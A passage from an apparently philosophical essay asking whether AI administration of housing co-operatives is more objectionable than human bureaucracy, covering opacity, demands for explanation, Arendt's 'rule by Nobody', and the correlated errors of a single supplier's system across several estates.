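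Rule by software may even improve a tenant's position. Under a committee, a tenant who wants a larger flat has to please five neighbours, and many people would rather be refused by software than have to stay on good terms with the neighbours who decide. Members' consent and a working right of recall answer this objection better than they answer the others. It applies to voluntary associations as well as states, but only when recall has failed or the supplier has gained power that members can't check. The objection would be serious from the first day under Charter B, which lets only the administrator call a meeting.

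### Are human bureaucracies any better?

Defenders of AI administration reply to all these arguments that human organisations have the same faults. A letter from a large housing association may come from "the Allocations Team". The applicant doesn't know who wrote it, can't see into that person's mind and will never meet her. Weber even counted impersonality among the strengths of bureaucracy, because officials who follow rules pay no attention to who is asking. Danaher himself borrows a comparison from the sociologist A. Aneesh, in which prices guide people in a market, rules in a bureaucracy and algorithms in an algocracy. The three overlap, and most large organisations already combine them.

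This reply weakens the argument from opacity most. If a decision were illegitimate whenever people couldn't trace the thinking behind it, hardly any human decision would be legitimate. Danaher can still say that software widens an existing gap between those who understand and those who don't. That is a reason to worry more about complicated systems than simple ones, but it doesn't establish a sharp line between machines and officials.

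The demand for explanation still holds because it doesn't require knowing anyone's private thoughts. Lazar points out that officials can say what procedure they followed, what evidence they had and who authorised them, without analysing their private motives. An AI-run organisation could meet the same demand. The argument therefore counts equally against a secretive housing department and a secretive AI administrator, and an AI administrator that keeps good records might explain its decisions better than the department.

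Comparing the administrator to a bureaucracy does not answer Dorfman and Harel, who object to putting the wrong kind of agent in an official's place, because even a slow and faceless civil servant is the right kind. Their argument still holds for punishment and war, and in a weaker form for expelling a member. In *On Violence* (1970), Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" and thought it could be the worst tyranny, since no one answers for what it does. If she was right, resembling a bureaucracy is hardly a defence. But the co-operative can avoid her charge more easily than a ministry can, by naming one person who answers for the administrator.

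Another problem with the reply is that a bureaucracy consists of many people who make different mistakes, while one supplier's system may run hundreds of estates and make the same mistake on all of them. Lazar observes that the head of Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, could influence bail decisions in dozens of places at once by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness.

Suppose a suitable family applies to three estates, each with its own committee that rejects 5% of suitable applicants. If the committees err independently, the chance that all three reject the family is 1 in 8,000. If all three estates instead use one system with the same error rate, and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 1 in 20. The members of each estate may have validly consented to their own estate's use of the system, but nobody has voted on the combined effect, and the family has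 no vote in any of the three estates.
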